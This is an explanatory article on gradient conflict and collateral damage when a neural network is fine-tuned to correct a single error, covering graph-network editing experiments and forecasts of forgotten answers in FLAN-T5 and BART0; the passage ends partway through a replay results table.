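# Gradient conflicts when a neural network is fine-tuned to correct an error, and how projection limits the damage

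## How correcting one error can damage what a network already knows

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers, a little at a time, so that the function gives the right answers on a collection of examples. Trained networks still make mistakes, and the most direct remedy is fine-tuning, which means training the network a little further on the one input it gets wrong until it gives the right answer. This usually fixes that input, but it also changes the answers to other inputs, including some that the network had right. *Editable Graph Neural Network for Node Classifications* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports an extreme case in which correcting a single item lowered a network's test accuracy from 68% to 19%, on average over 50 separate corrections.

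Several types of methods are designed to limit this damage by altering the update before applying it. Most start from the same short calculation.

### Parameters, loss and gradient

The network's adjustable numbers are called its parameters, or weights, and θ stands for the whole list of them. A loss is a number that measures how wrong the network is on an example. For a network that outputs probabilities, the usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gives the correct answer. The loss is about 0.1 if that probability is 90%, and about 3.9 if it is 2%. The loss on a set of examples is the average of their losses.

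The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each parameter. Each entry tells how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases and the others stay put. The gradient as a whole points in the direction in which the loss climbs most steeply, so training moves the other way:

θ_new = θ − η g

Here g is the gradient, and η is the learning rate, a small positive number that sets how far the step goes. Training takes many such steps.

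*Taylor Approximations*, a set of university lecture notes by Grosse (2021), explains that the gradient on a dataset is exactly the average of the gradients on its individual examples. Ordinary training is therefore a compromise among all the examples. When a network is fine-tuned on a single corrected example, meaning an input it gets wrong together with the answer it should give, the gradient on that example alone determines how the parameters change. This is the correction gradient g_c. Plain fine-tuning does not use the retained gradient g_r, which is the gradient on the retained data, meaning the examples that the network already handles and should go on handling.

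Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020) point out in *Editable Neural Networks* that in most architectures, the prediction for any single input depends on all the parameters, so an adjustment made for one input also affects predictions for others. Suppose a simple spam filter adds up a weight for every word in a message. If it wrongly flags a genuine invoice and the correction lowers the weight on the word "invoice", every later fraudulent invoice containing that word gets a lower spam score too. Sharing parameters also makes networks useful, because it lets them handle inputs they were not trained on. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, reviews a decade of work on this problem and traces both the ability to generalise and the forgetting to the single set of shared weights.

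The damage from a correction resembles catastrophic forgetting on a smaller scale. Catastrophic forgetting is the abrupt loss of earlier learning when a network trains on something new, and *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that deep networks are still prone to it. McCloskey and Cohen drew attention to the problem in 1989 with a network that had learned 17 sums involving the number one. French recounts that after the network began training on sums involving two, its accuracy on the original sums fell from 100% to 20% within five training trials.

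### Why anyone patches a single error

The clean solution is to add the corrected example to the original training data and train again from scratch. Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026) observe in *CrispEdit* that this is also the slowest and most expensive solution for a large language model, and it has to be repeated because facts change and users keep finding faults. An engineer can instead leave the network unchanged and override it with a lookup table of known mistakes. Sinitsin and colleagues describe both workarounds and point out that the table fails if the input changes even slightly, as when a photograph is taken from another angle or a question is reworded. Because the table's entries are independent, correcting one answer neither damages nor improves the others.

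Fine-tuning on the single example falls between the two, and researchers judge it against three aims. In *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) illustrate them with a language model from 2019 that still favours Theresa May as UK prime minister when the answer should be Boris Johnson. The correction should change the answer to that question (which they call reliability), carry over to rewordings such as "Who is the UK PM?" (generality), and leave unrelated answers alone, such as which team Messi plays for (locality).

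The second and third aims are hard to reconcile because both depend on the same sharing of parameters. The correction has to apply to rewordings but not beyond them, and a single example does not specify that limit. Mitchell and colleagues report that fine-tuning on one example tends to overfit, or fit the example too narrowly, and fails at both aims, even with a limit on how far the parameters may move. In their experiments, continuing to train on the original data alongside the correction, a form of replay, protected unrelated answers better. It still generalised poorly, and it requires keeping the full training set.

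### What one step does to the retained loss

How much harm a correction does depends on how the two gradients lie relative to each other, and on the shape of the retained loss around the current parameters. Write L_r for the average loss on the retained data. Taylor's theorem approximates a smooth function near a point from its value, slope and curvature at that point. For a small change Δ in the parameters, the version in Grosse's notes reads:

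L_r(θ + Δ) ≈ L_r(θ) + g_r · Δ + ½ Δᵀ H Δ

The dot stands for the inner product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. H is the Hessian of the retained loss, a square table of its second derivatives, which records how the slopes themselves change as the parameters move. One correction step changes the parameters by Δ = −η g_c. Substituting that gives

change in L_r ≈ −η (g_r · g_c) + ½ η² (g_cᵀ H g_c)

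The first term is the change in the retained loss due to its slope. If the inner product of the two gradients is positive, a small step that helps the corrected example also lowers the retained loss. If it is zero, the step leaves the retained loss unchanged to first order. If it is negative, the minus sign in front makes the term positive and the retained loss rises, which is called gradient conflict. Because the inner product is symmetric, a small gradient step on the retained data would also raise the loss on the corrected example.

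Fort, Nowak and colleagues (2019), in *Stiffness*, derive the same first term for any pair of examples. They also use its cosine version, which divides the inner product by the lengths of the two gradients so that only the angle between them matters. The cosine is −1 when the gradients point in opposite directions, 0 when they are perpendicular, and 1 when they point in the same direction.

The second term depends on curvature. The quantity g_cᵀ H g_c is the curvature of the retained loss along the direction of the correction, multiplied by the squared length of the gradient. If the curvature is positive, the loss bends upwards, and moving in that direction raises it more than the slope alone would suggest. This term has no minus sign because the step enters it twice, so reversing the step would turn a harmful first term into a helpful one but leave the second unchanged.

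Both terms are easier to read when written using the distance d that the parameters travel, which is η times the length of g_c. The first term is then −d times the length of g_r times the cosine, and the second is ½d² times the curvature along the step.

Take a network with just two parameters, and let

g_c = (−3, 4), g_r = (1, 0), η = 0.1

The inner product is (−3 × 1) + (4 × 0) = −3, so the gradients conflict. Their lengths are 5 and 1, so the cosine is −3/5 = −0.6. The step changes the parameters by −0.1 × (−3, 4) = (0.3, −0.4). Judging by the slope alone, the retained loss should rise by 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. All of that rise comes from the first parameter, which increases by 0.3 where the retained loss has a slope of 1. The second parameter moves further but adds nothing to this estimate. Projection methods use this fact by removing the component of the update that lies along protected directions.

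By the same first-order estimate, the loss on the corrected example falls by 0.1 × 25 = 2.5. This is much larger than the 0.3 rise, but it applies to only one example, whereas the 0.3 is an average over all the retained ones. A rise of 0.3 in the average negative log-probability means that the typical probability the network assigns to a correct answer shrinks by about a quarter.

A smaller learning rate does not remove the problem. Each step is smaller, but the network's answer still has to change, so the correction takes more steps and moves the weights roughly as far in total. The expansion applies to this total displacement as well as to a single step. If g_c keeps about the same direction throughout, ten steps at a tenth of the learning rate do about as much harm as one full step, in both terms of the expansion.

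Fort and colleagues offer some evidence on whether gradients conflict in real networks. They trained image classifiers and compared the gradients of pairs of ordinary images at various stages. Before training, a gradient step on one image helped only other images of the same class. As training went on, it came to help images of other classes too. Once the network began to overfit, both effects faded towards zero, so a step on one image no longer had a consistent effect on the others. These measurements use true labels and average over many images. An average near zero can still include many individual conflicts, and an example being corrected tends to have a large gradient because the network gets it wrong.

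Sinitsin and colleagues tested something closer to a correction. They took a classifier with a 6.3% error rate on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and fine-tuned it on one test image at a time, restarting from the same network for each of 1,000 edits. Plain gradient descent needed about three and a half steps per image and shifted the test error by 3.8 percentage points on average. Most of the damage was to images from the edited image's original class. However, each image received a label drawn at random from the ten classes, so most of these edits taught the network something false. If images of one class have gradients that agree, then training the network to give one of them a wrong label will also push the others towards that label. A true correction may well do less damage to them, so the 3.8 points are better read as a measure of how far edits spread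 than as the damage caused by fixing a real mistake.

### Two complications in a trained network

The worked example gave the retained loss a slope of 1. A well-trained network would seldom have so steep a slope, because training reduces much the same loss until it levels off. At an exact minimum, g_r is zero, so the first term vanishes for any direction of correction and only the curvature term remains. Ikram and colleagues start from this case when they derive their method for language models. The loss does not curve downwards in any direction at a minimum, so to this order of approximation a correction can only raise the retained loss or leave it unchanged.

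Two corrections of equal length can raise the loss by very different amounts, depending on their direction. According to Grosse, the Hessian of a trained network typically has a few directions of strong positive curvature and many in which the loss is flat, because the network has more parameters than it needs.

Even when fine-tuning starts at a minimum, the gradients can soon conflict. After the first step, the retained gradient is no longer zero but roughly −η H g_c. Its inner product with g_c is −η (g_cᵀ H g_c), which is negative when the curvature along g_c is positive. Any method that checks the inner product only at the start will miss this conflict.

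Real models fall between the example, where the slope is steep, and a minimum, where it is flat. Ikram and colleagues caution that developers typically stop training large language models before convergence, to avoid overfitting, and that any retained sample only approximates the original training data. The retained gradient may therefore be small but not negligible. When there is conflict and the curvature is positive, the second term overtakes the first once the distance travelled exceeds twice the length of g_r, times the absolute value of the cosine, divided by the curvature. The cosine alone doesn't determine how large the rise will be. If the retained gradient in the example shrinks from (1, 0) to (0.01, 0), the cosine is still −0.6, but the predicted rise drops from 0.3 to 0.003.

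The other complication is that g_r is the mean of the gradients on individual examples. It can be close to zero because all of them are small or, more dangerously, because large ones cancel. Suppose that the retained data consist of two examples, each with two possible answers, and that the network gives the right answer to each with a probability of 55%, a loss of 0.6. If their gradients are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), the average is zero and doesn't conflict with g_c. To first order, the same correction step as before, (0.3, −0.4), raises the loss on the first example by 0.45 and lowers the loss on the second by 0.45, so the mean stays at 0.6. But the probability of the right answer falls from 55% to 35% on the first example, which the network now gets wrong, and rises to 86% on the second, which it already got right.

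Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Gradient Rewiring for Editable Graph Neural Network Training* that their method, which protects the average loss on the training data, can let the loss on part of that data rise while the average holds steady or even falls. The answers that change may have no visible connection to the correction. In *What Will My Model Forget?*, Jin and Ren (2024) describe a language model that was corrected on a question about research methods and then no longer recognised two questions about losing weight as duplicates.

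### Counting corrections and damage

Two numbers summarise most experiments in this field. The edit success rate is the share of corrected examples that the updated model gets right. Drawdown is the fall in test accuracy that a correction causes, in percentage points. Both are needed to judge a correction, because a network that never changes has zero drawdown, and one that gives the corrected answer to every question has a perfect success rate on that correction.

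Researchers define the success rate differently, and some of the differences are large enough to make comparisons unreliable. Jin and Ren fine-tune for a fixed number of steps and then check the corrected example itself. Sinitsin and colleagues count a correction as successful only if it takes no more than ten gradient steps. Mitchell and colleagues (2021) also test rewordings of the corrected input, so their figure combines reliability with generality and is usually harder to raise.

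Definitions of drawdown vary more. Sinitsin and colleagues define it as the mean absolute difference in test error before and after an edit. Jiang and colleagues define it in nearly the same words for test accuracy, but some of their drawdowns are negative, so they evidently report the signed difference, with a negative value meaning that accuracy improved. In *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022) define drawdown for question answering and fact checking as the share of unrelated inputs on which the edited model's answer differs from the original model's.

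That last version, the share of answers that change, detects damage that accuracy can hide. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 test questions correctly, and a correction spoils 40 of those answers but repairs 35 of the wrong ones. Accuracy falls by only half a percentage point, but at least 75 answers (7.5%) have changed, and the 35 repairs do little for someone who relied on one of the 40 spoiled answers. The repairs offset most of the damage in the accuracy figure, just as changes in loss cancelled in the two-example case. The share of changed answers is therefore a better measure of whether a correction left the rest alone, but much of the literature reports accuracy.

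The measured damage also depends on the choice of test questions. Mitchell and colleagues fine-tuned T5-large, a language model with 770 million parameters, on ten corrections at once. When they drew unrelated test questions at random, 5.4% of the answers changed. When they picked questions that closely resembled the corrected ones but should have kept their answers, 10.9% changed. A low drawdown on random questions therefore does not rule out damage to the answers to similar questions.

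## Measuring gradient mismatch when one graph node is corrected

In October 2024, Jiang and colleagues investigated why a single correction makes some networks lose so much accuracy. They compared the correction gradient with the retained gradient in graph neural networks, which classify items, called nodes, using the links between them. In Cora, one of their datasets, the nodes are scientific publications, the links are citations, and the network sorts the publications into seven classes. In Amazon Photo, the nodes are products, and a link joins two products that customers often buy together.

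### Why an edit spreads through a graph

A multilayer perceptron (MLP), the plainest kind of neural network, classifies a publication from its own features, which in Cora record the words it contains. A graph neural network also uses the features of the publication's neighbours, through a process called message passing. One layer of a graph convolutional network (GCN), a common design, computes

X_new = σ(Ã X W)

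The rows of X hold the nodes' current features. Multiplying by Ã, a table of the links, replaces each node's features with a weighted combination of its own and its neighbours'. The weights W, which all the nodes share, then transform the result. σ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. After two layers, a node's prediction depends on every node within two links of it.

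Jiang and colleagues describe an edit to one node as a ripple that can run through the whole graph. The edit affects other nodes because it changes weights that all nodes share, and this happens even in an MLP, which does not use the graph's links. Correcting an MLP on one publication leaves the first-layer weights for words absent from that publication unchanged, because a feature of zero contributes nothing to their gradient. Message passing widens the effect, so correcting a two-layer GCN can change the weights for every word found in any publication within two links of the corrected one. Each of those weights affects the predictions for all publications within two links of one that contains the word.

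### Fifty corrections on each graph

Jiang and colleagues trained an MLP and two message-passing networks, a GCN and GraphSAGE. They picked a misclassified node at random from a validation set and ran gradient descent on the loss for that node alone. They made 50 such edits, each starting from the same trained network, and averaged the results.

Jiang and colleagues plotted three quantities during the edit on four datasets. The loss on the corrected node falls, as intended. The average loss on the training nodes rises, and much faster in the two graph networks than in the MLP. The distance between the gradients of these two losses starts out large and falls close to zero, but the training loss stays high. Jiang and colleagues attribute the damage to the large initial distance, and conclude that graph networks are harder to edit because their gradients differ more.

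On all eight datasets, plain gradient descent on one node also reduced test accuracy more in both graph networks than in the MLP. The table gives the mean drop (drawdown) in percentage points, with the standard deviation over the 50 edits.

| Dataset | MLP | GCN | GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 3.85 ± 0.33 | 5.03 ± 6.40 | 4.54 ± 5.32 |
| Coauthor-CS | 0.41 ± 0.05 | 3.30 ± 2.22 | 5.01 ± 5.32 |
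| Amazon Computers | 6.78 ± 0.48 | 43.09 ± 22.32 | 61.15 ± 20.33 |
| Amazon Photo | 6.81 ± 0.91 | 65.08 ± 20.13 | 55.32 ± 29.35 |
| Flickr | 11.16 ± 1.23 | 37.25 ± 10.20 | 31.88 ± 12.20 |
| Reddit | 7.73 ± 0.97 | 20.32 ± 11.30 | 40.71 ± 20.30 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 2.69 ± 0.40 | 46.50 ± 14.90 | 36.68 ± 10.10 |
| ogbn-products | 0.20 ± 3.40 | 20.71 ± 0.94 | 4.38 ± 2.10 |

On Amazon Photo, the GCN had about 94% accuracy before the edit and the MLP had 90%. After the edit, the GCN averaged 29% and the MLP 83%. Both networks classified the corrected node correctly every time. On Flickr, however, only 83% of the MLP's corrections succeeded, so its lower drawdown there is partly due to the failed corrections.

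The damage varies widely from one edit to the next in the graph networks, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to the random choice of node. For the GCN on Cora, the standard deviation is larger than the mean, and the gap of 1.18 points between the GCN and the MLP is only about 1.3 times its standard error. Chance could easily account for that gap, but not for the one on Amazon Photo.

Link density may explain some of the differences between datasets. Cora has about two links per node and Coauthor-CS between four and five, while the two Amazon graphs have 16 to 18. A correction should spread further in denser graphs, and the drawdowns on the Amazon graphs are roughly ten times as large as on the other two. But Reddit is by far the densest of the eight datasets, and the GCN lost less accuracy there than on either Amazon graph, so density cannot explain all of the differences.

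### What the distance between gradients measures

Jiang and colleagues call their measure "gradient RMSE", for root-mean-squared error, but the formula takes no mean. It is the ordinary Euclidean distance between the two gradients, and its square is

‖g_r − g_c‖² = ‖g_r‖² + ‖g_c‖² − 2 (g_r · g_c)

The double bars denote length. Only the last term depends on whether the gradients conflict, and it shrinks as g_r gets shorter. The earlier correction gradient g_c = (−3, 4), which has length 5, illustrates this when paired with several retained gradients.

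| Retained gradient | Distance from g_c | Inner product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 5.66 | −3 | −0.6 |
| (0.01, 0) | 5.01 | −0.03 | −0.6 |
| (−0.01, 0) | 4.99 | 0.03 | 0.6 |
| (0, 0), the mean of (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0) | 5 | 0 | undefined |

A retained gradient of (0.01, 0) conflicts with the correction and one of (−0.01, 0) agrees with it, yet their distances from g_c differ by less than half a percent. Both distances are nearly equal to the length of g_c.

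In *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, Kwapong (2026) trained small image classifiers on one task and then another. When a network had learned the first task well, its gradient on that task was only 2% to 7% as long as its gradient on the new one. At 7%, the distance between the two gradients is 93% to 107% of the new gradient's length, whatever their directions.

The length of g_c depends on the size of the network's error on the node and on how strongly the network's output responds to changes in the weights. At a given learning rate, a longer gradient produces a longer step, and the curvature term in the expansion grows with the square of the step's length. A large initial distance could therefore accompany heavy damage even if the two gradients were perpendicular.

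A different problem arises later in the curve, where the distance can be small even though the training loss is high. Once the network gets the corrected node right with confidence, g_c is close to zero, so the distance is small whenever g_r is small as well. But a small g_r only means that the training loss is nearly flat at the current weights, not that it is low. The distance depends only on the current slopes, so it doesn't measure how much the earlier steps have changed the training loss.

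The study shows that fitting one misclassified node raises the loss on the training nodes and that graph networks lose more test accuracy than an MLP, but it only suggests that opposing gradients are the cause. The distance between the gradients depends on their lengths as well as on how much they oppose each other, and averages over 50 edits don't show whether the edits with the greatest distance also did the most damage. Jiang and colleagues' later remedy uses the sign of the inner product instead of the distance.

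### Measures that capture direction

The cosine ignores the gradients' lengths, but it is unreliable when one gradient is very short, because a small disturbance can then greatly change that gradient's direction. *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) describes an experiment in which the second of two tasks was gradually changed from matching the first to contradicting it. Forgetting increased as the gradients became more opposed, but between the two extremes the cosine varied widely, partly because one of the gradients could be small. The paper treats the overlap between gradients as "a local diagnostic of task conflict" rather than a complete theory of forgetting.

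The mean of (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0) looks harmless because the two cancel, and comparing individual examples avoids this. Fort and colleagues define a second version of stiffness that keeps only the sign of each inner product. A pair scores +1 if a small step on one example helps the other and −1 if it harms it, although these scores can still cancel when averaged. They found the sign version clearer for comparing examples from different classes, and the cosine more useful within a class.

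Gradient confusion measures the worst conflict between any two examples' gradients. *The Impact of Neural Network Overparameterization on Gradient Confusion* (2019) defines it as a bound on how negative their inner product can be. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022), which reviews such measures, reports that the 2019 paper's experiments used the lowest cosine instead. For the two cancelling examples, the worst inner product with g_c is −4.5, which correctly identifies the example that the correction would spoil. However, the measure was meant to explain how fast networks train, and a low value for one pair does not show how many other answers are at risk.

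### Whether alignment predicts forgetting

Several groups tested such measures in 2026. They trained on whole tasks or large sets of questions, so their results are only indirect evidence about correcting a single node.

In *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested five language models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families on four sets of questions. They trained each model on the questions it got wrong and checked which of its originally correct answers became wrong. For each originally correct answer, they computed the inner product between its gradient and the gradient for the questions being learned. Among the answers with a negative inner product, they compared the one-third whose inner products were largest in magnitude with the one-third whose inner products were smallest in magnitude.

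On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the smallest Qwen model lost 48.9% of the strongly conflicting answers and 1.4% of the weakly conflicting ones. The models lost a larger share of the strongly conflicting answers in all 20 combinations of model and test, but the difference was sometimes small. On medical questions, Llama 3.2 3B lost 12.6% of the strongly conflicting answers and 11.1% of the weakly conflicting ones.

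The sign of the inner product alone would have predicted forgetting poorly. The group sizes imply that about 840 of the 877 MMLU questions the smallest Qwen model had right were in conflict with the training, yet it forgot only 188. Using the magnitude improved the prediction a great deal, but that does not show that conflict made those answers vulnerable. The inner product grows with the length of the gradient, which tends to be longer for answers the model only just gets right than for those it gives with confidence, and barely correct answers would be easy to lose even without conflict.

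Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Drift and Dependence*, also found that a negative cosine did not by itself distinguish mild forgetting from severe. They trained image classifiers with replay and measured a modified cosine that gives less weight to directions in which the gradients fluctuate strongly. It averaged about −0.5 on a sequence of digit-recognition tasks that helped one another, and about −0.85 on a sequence of tasks that interfered. Across these runs, more negative values went with more forgetting. The correlation was −0.89, slightly stronger than the −0.84 for the ordinary cosine.

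The modified cosine also correlated with forgetting on harder sets of photographs, with correlations from −0.65 to −0.95 for two methods that simply combine the gradients on stored and new examples. With iCaRL, which classifies an image by comparing it with averages of stored examples, the correlation was weak and had the wrong sign.

Gradient cosine was least useful for predicting damage in language models trained on one subject after another. In *Geometry Conflict*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on 14 subjects. Across 1,820 pairs of an old and a new subject, the rank correlation between the average gradient cosine and the immediate change in the old subject's score was 0.03, where 1 means that both quantities put the pairs in the same order and values around 0 mean that the orders are unrelated. The largest drop was 12.9 percentage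 points in history after the model learned maths, despite a gradient cosine of +0.42. The 12 worst drops they list all came with positive cosines.

There may have been too little conflict for the cosine to detect, since only 1% to 3% of the cosines in each type of layer were negative. Three of the four training methods were also designed to limit forgetting, which could weaken any link between gradients and damage. Even so, the result shows that a positive cosine does not guarantee safety.

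Kwapong's experiments suggest why a positive cosine can accompany a large loss. Kwapong divided the early damage to the first task into the slope and curvature terms of the expansion, and compared each with the eventual forgetting. In well-trained networks that forgot slowly, the rank correlations with forgetting on three datasets were 0.01, −0.29 and 0.04 for the slope term and 0.84, 0.71 and 0.87 for the curvature term. Those networks lost only about one percentage point of accuracy on average, but curvature was also the better predictor where average losses were 19 to 35 points.

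The exception was a small network that reached only 78% accuracy on its tasks. When forgetting was slow, its gradient on the first task was 94% as long as its gradient on the second, and the slope term predicted forgetting better than curvature did (0.43 versus 0.17). All of these networks are small, with fewer than 300,000 parameters. The graph networks that Jiang and colleagues edited probably resemble the well-trained ones, since they had been trained for hundreds of passes over their data. If so, the angle between the gradients at the start of an edit may explain little of a 65-point drawdown.

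Conflict still matters, because curvature creates it as the weights move, and it can be detected by measuring over the whole run. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability* (2026) derives an upper bound on forgetting from the squared learning rates and the sum, over all steps, of the learning rate times the inner product. For very small steps, the negative of that sum is the change in the retained loss. Summing g_r · g_c this way during the node edits would have shown which steps raised the training loss, and the total would have stayed negative after both gradients had become small.

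## Which earlier answers FLAN-T5 loses when one answer is corrected

In February 2024, Jin and Ren tried to predict which answers a language model would start getting wrong after another answer was corrected, so that a developer could protect them while making the correction. A drop in average accuracy does not identify those answers. Jin and Ren used BART0 and FLAN-T5, models from 2022 with 400 million to 3 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards.

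### How the answer flips

Their main example is the research-methods correction that spoiled an answer about losing weight. The corrected question comes from a public relations test and asks which of four activities is not a type of research suitable for evaluation. FLAN-T5 chose "media release". The answer key gives "behavior study", so Jin and Ren trained the model to say that. Afterwards it labelled "How can you lose weight quickly?" and "How do I lose weight in a short time?", a pair from its earlier training, as "not duplicates". (A media release is not research, so the model's first answer looks right, and this correction may have taught it a mistake.)

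A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Only the differences between logits matter, because adding the same amount to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. These are the logits for the first token of each answer:

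| Question | Token | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research (corrected) | Behavior | −2.56 | −1.72 | +0.84 |
| Research (corrected) | Media | −2.03 | −2.18 | −0.15 |
| Research (corrected) | Not | −6.05 | −9.43 | −3.38 |
| Research (corrected) | Duplicates | −6.24 | −10.02 | −3.78 |
| Weight loss (retained) | Not | −2.30 | −2.56 | −0.26 |
| Weight loss (retained) | Duplicates | −2.23 | −2.63 | −0.40 |

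On the research question, "Behavior" overtakes "Media", as intended. "Not" and "Duplicates" fall much further, but this does not affect the answer because neither was likely to start it. A small part of their fall carries over to the weight-loss question, where they are the leading candidates. There, "Duplicates" was only 0.07 ahead of "Not", giving it odds of about 52 to 48. It fell by 0.14 more than "Not" and ended 0.07 behind.

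Jin and Ren describe the changes on the retained example as proportional to those on the corrected one. The proportions here are 8% for "Not" and 11% for "Duplicates", and the flip depends on this difference. If both proportions had been 11%, the gap between the tokens would have moved by only about 0.04, and "Duplicates" would still have scored higher.

### The kernel that links two examples

The transfer follows from the same first-order approximation as gradient conflict, applied to the logits instead of the loss. Let z(x) be the list of logits on an example x, and let J(x) be the table of their gradients, with one row for each logit and one column for each parameter. By the chain rule, the correction gradient is

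g_c = J(x_c)ᵀ e_c

Here x_c is the corrected example, and e_c is the gradient of its loss with respect to its logits. For the usual loss, e_c is the list of predicted probabilities, with 1 subtracted from the entry for the right token. A step of −η g_c changes the logits of a retained example x_r, and those of x_c itself, by

Δz(x_r) ≈ −η K(x_r, x_c) e_c

Δz(x_c) ≈ −η K(x_c, x_c) e_c

where K(a, b) = J(a) J(b)ᵀ. Each entry of K is the inner product of two gradients, one for a logit on the first example and one for a logit on the second. Researchers call K the empirical neural tangent kernel. Solving the second equation for e_c and substituting the result into the first gives

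Δz(x_r) ≈ K(x_r, x_c) K(x_c, x_c)⁻¹ Δz(x_c)

For a single retained example, the inner product g_r · g_c equals e_rᵀ K(x_r, x_c) e_c, where e_r is defined for the retained example as e_c is for the corrected one. This reduces the kernel to a single number that gives the change in the loss. The full kernel also shows which tokens' scores rise and fall, and therefore whether the answer changes.

The kernel also helps explain why "Not" and "Duplicates" moved so far on the research question. Their probabilities were close to zero, so their entries in e_c were too, and the loss had little direct effect on their logits. But all the logits depend on the same lower layers, so changing those layers to favour "Behavior" also moves the logits of other tokens.

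Computing the kernel exactly takes a backward pass for every logit, and each pass takes roughly as much work as finding one gradient. With a vocabulary of 30,000 to 50,000 tokens, a five-token answer has 150,000 to 250,000 logits, and a forecaster would have to repeat the calculation for every retained example. The kernel is easy to compute only if the correction changes nothing but the model's output layer, because the gradients are then the vectors that enter that layer. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which applies the same analysis to models that refuse harmless requests, still approximates the kernel to avoid running out of memory and considers only the first token of each answer.

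### Forecasting losses from past corrections

Jin and Ren looked for ways to forecast lost answers with less computation. They collected questions that each model got wrong, using MMLU for FLAN-T5 and test tasks from P3, a public collection of language tasks written as prompts, for BART0. They corrected each question separately with 30 gradient steps, or 100 when they trained only the output layer. To check for lost answers, they used 3,600 examples, 100 from each of 36 P3 training tasks. The models initially answered about half of these correctly. They recorded which right answers each correction turned wrong, fitted the forecasting methods to some of the corrections and tested them on others.

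The simplest forecast uses no information about the new correction. For each retained example, it counts how many past corrections made the model answer that example wrongly, and predicts that the model will lose the answer if the count reaches a threshold.

The logit-based forecast replaces the kernel product with a much smaller table. A second network learns to represent each example as one short vector per output token, and the inner products of these vectors determine how much of each logit change transfers. The forecast adds the transferred changes to the old logits and checks whether the right token still has the highest logit. To keep the table small, Jin and Ren apply the same proportions to every word in the vocabulary, so the table cannot fully represent differences like the one between "Not" and "Duplicates". They also tried an untrained version that uses the language model's final-layer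 vectors. Its kernel is exact when only the output layer changes.

The representation-based forecast skips the logits. A network turns each example into a single vector, and the predicted probability of a loss is

P(forgotten) = σ(h_r · h_c + b_r)

Here h_r and h_c are the vectors for the retained and corrected examples, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The term b_r is the log-odds that a past correction spoiled this retained example, so the network mainly has to learn what depends on the particular pair of retained and corrected examples.

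Only 1% to 10% of the retained examples were forgotten, so a forecast that never predicted a loss would be right at least 90% of the time. Jin and Ren therefore report F1, which combines the share of predicted losses that occur (precision) with the share of actual losses that the forecast predicts (recall). A perfect forecast scores 100. In the table, LoRA is a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones.

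| Model and weights trained | Frequency threshold | Fixed logit | Trained logit | Representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART0, output layer | 63.0 | 69.6 | 73.4 | 79.3 |
| BART0, all weights | 55.8 | 43.3 | 57.2 | 67.2 |
| FLAN-T5-large, output layer | 60.0 | 68.4 | 61.1 | 67.8 |
| FLAN-T5-large, LoRA | 43.9 | 19.5 | 36.5 | 48.7 |
| FLAN-T5-large, all weights | 48.4 | 12.7 | 40.9 | 51.5 |
| FLAN-T5-3B, output layer | 63.6 | 59.0 | 55.1 | 65.9 |
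| FLAN-T5-3B, LoRA | 41.4 | 17.5 | 31.4 | 43.0 |

The fixed logit forecast does reasonably well when only the output layer changes, but it still misses many losses or predicts losses that don't occur. This is because the kernel relation is a first-order approximation for one step, and each correction took 100 steps. The forecast's score drops sharply when the deeper layers change too. Training the table helps, but the logit forecast then beats the frequency threshold only on BART0, and only narrowly. Jin and Ren attribute its failure on FLAN-T5 to the simplified kernel.

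The representation forecast beats the frequency threshold in every row, but on FLAN-T5 its lead is only 1.6 to 4.7 points when the deeper layers change. Much of the forecasts' success there comes from identifying answers that are fragile whatever the correction, and an answer at odds of 52 to 48 is likely to be one of them. The forecasts also transfer poorly to corrections from kinds of tasks that the forecaster had not seen. For BART0, the F1 of the representation forecast fell from 75 to 50, that of the frequency threshold from 60 to 46, and that of the trained logit forecast from 64 to 31.

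### One correction and many

BART0 lost 8.0% of its exact-match score, the share of answers that match the reference exactly, after a single correction that trained all its weights. No FLAN-T5 set-up lost as much as 0.15%. The two models were corrected on different questions, so the gap may not be due to the models alone.

These are percentages of the original score, not percentage points. BART0's 8.0% is a fall of about 4 points from 50.5%, and the largest FLAN-T5 loss is a net two or three answers out of 3,600. Answers that changed from wrong to right must have offset most of the losses, because spoiling even 1% of the roughly 1,700 answers that FLAN-T5-large had right would mean 17 fewer correct answers.

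FLAN-T5 lost much more of its performance when errors were corrected in sequence than when a single error was corrected. After a sequence of corrections without replay, the FLAN-T5 models had lost between 3.3% and 5.5% of their scores, and BART0 had lost 9.3%. Jin and Ren used learning rates ten times lower for the sequences than for single corrections, so comparing the two sets of results understates the effect of repeated correction. When they ran the sequence on FLAN-T5-large at the higher rate, it lost 24.9% of its score instead of 3.3%.

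Later corrections also undid some of the earlier ones. Immediately after each correction, the models got more than 95% of the corrected examples right. By the end of the sequence, plain fine-tuning had preserved between 67% and 90% of them, except in FLAN-T5-large at the higher learning rate, where it preserved only 51%.

### Replaying the answers at risk

Jin and Ren then used the forecasts to choose examples for replay. During each 30-step correction, they replayed 24 examples from the retained data, training the model to reproduce its original outputs on them. If a correction endangers 10% of the retained data, 24 random picks will include two or three endangered examples on average, but if it endangers only 1%, they will usually include none.

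The table gives the percentage of the exact-match score lost by the end of a sequence.

| Examples replayed | BART0, all weights | FLAN-T5-large, LoRA | FLAN-T5-large, all weights | FLAN-T5-3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.27 | 5.46 | 3.30 | 4.38 |
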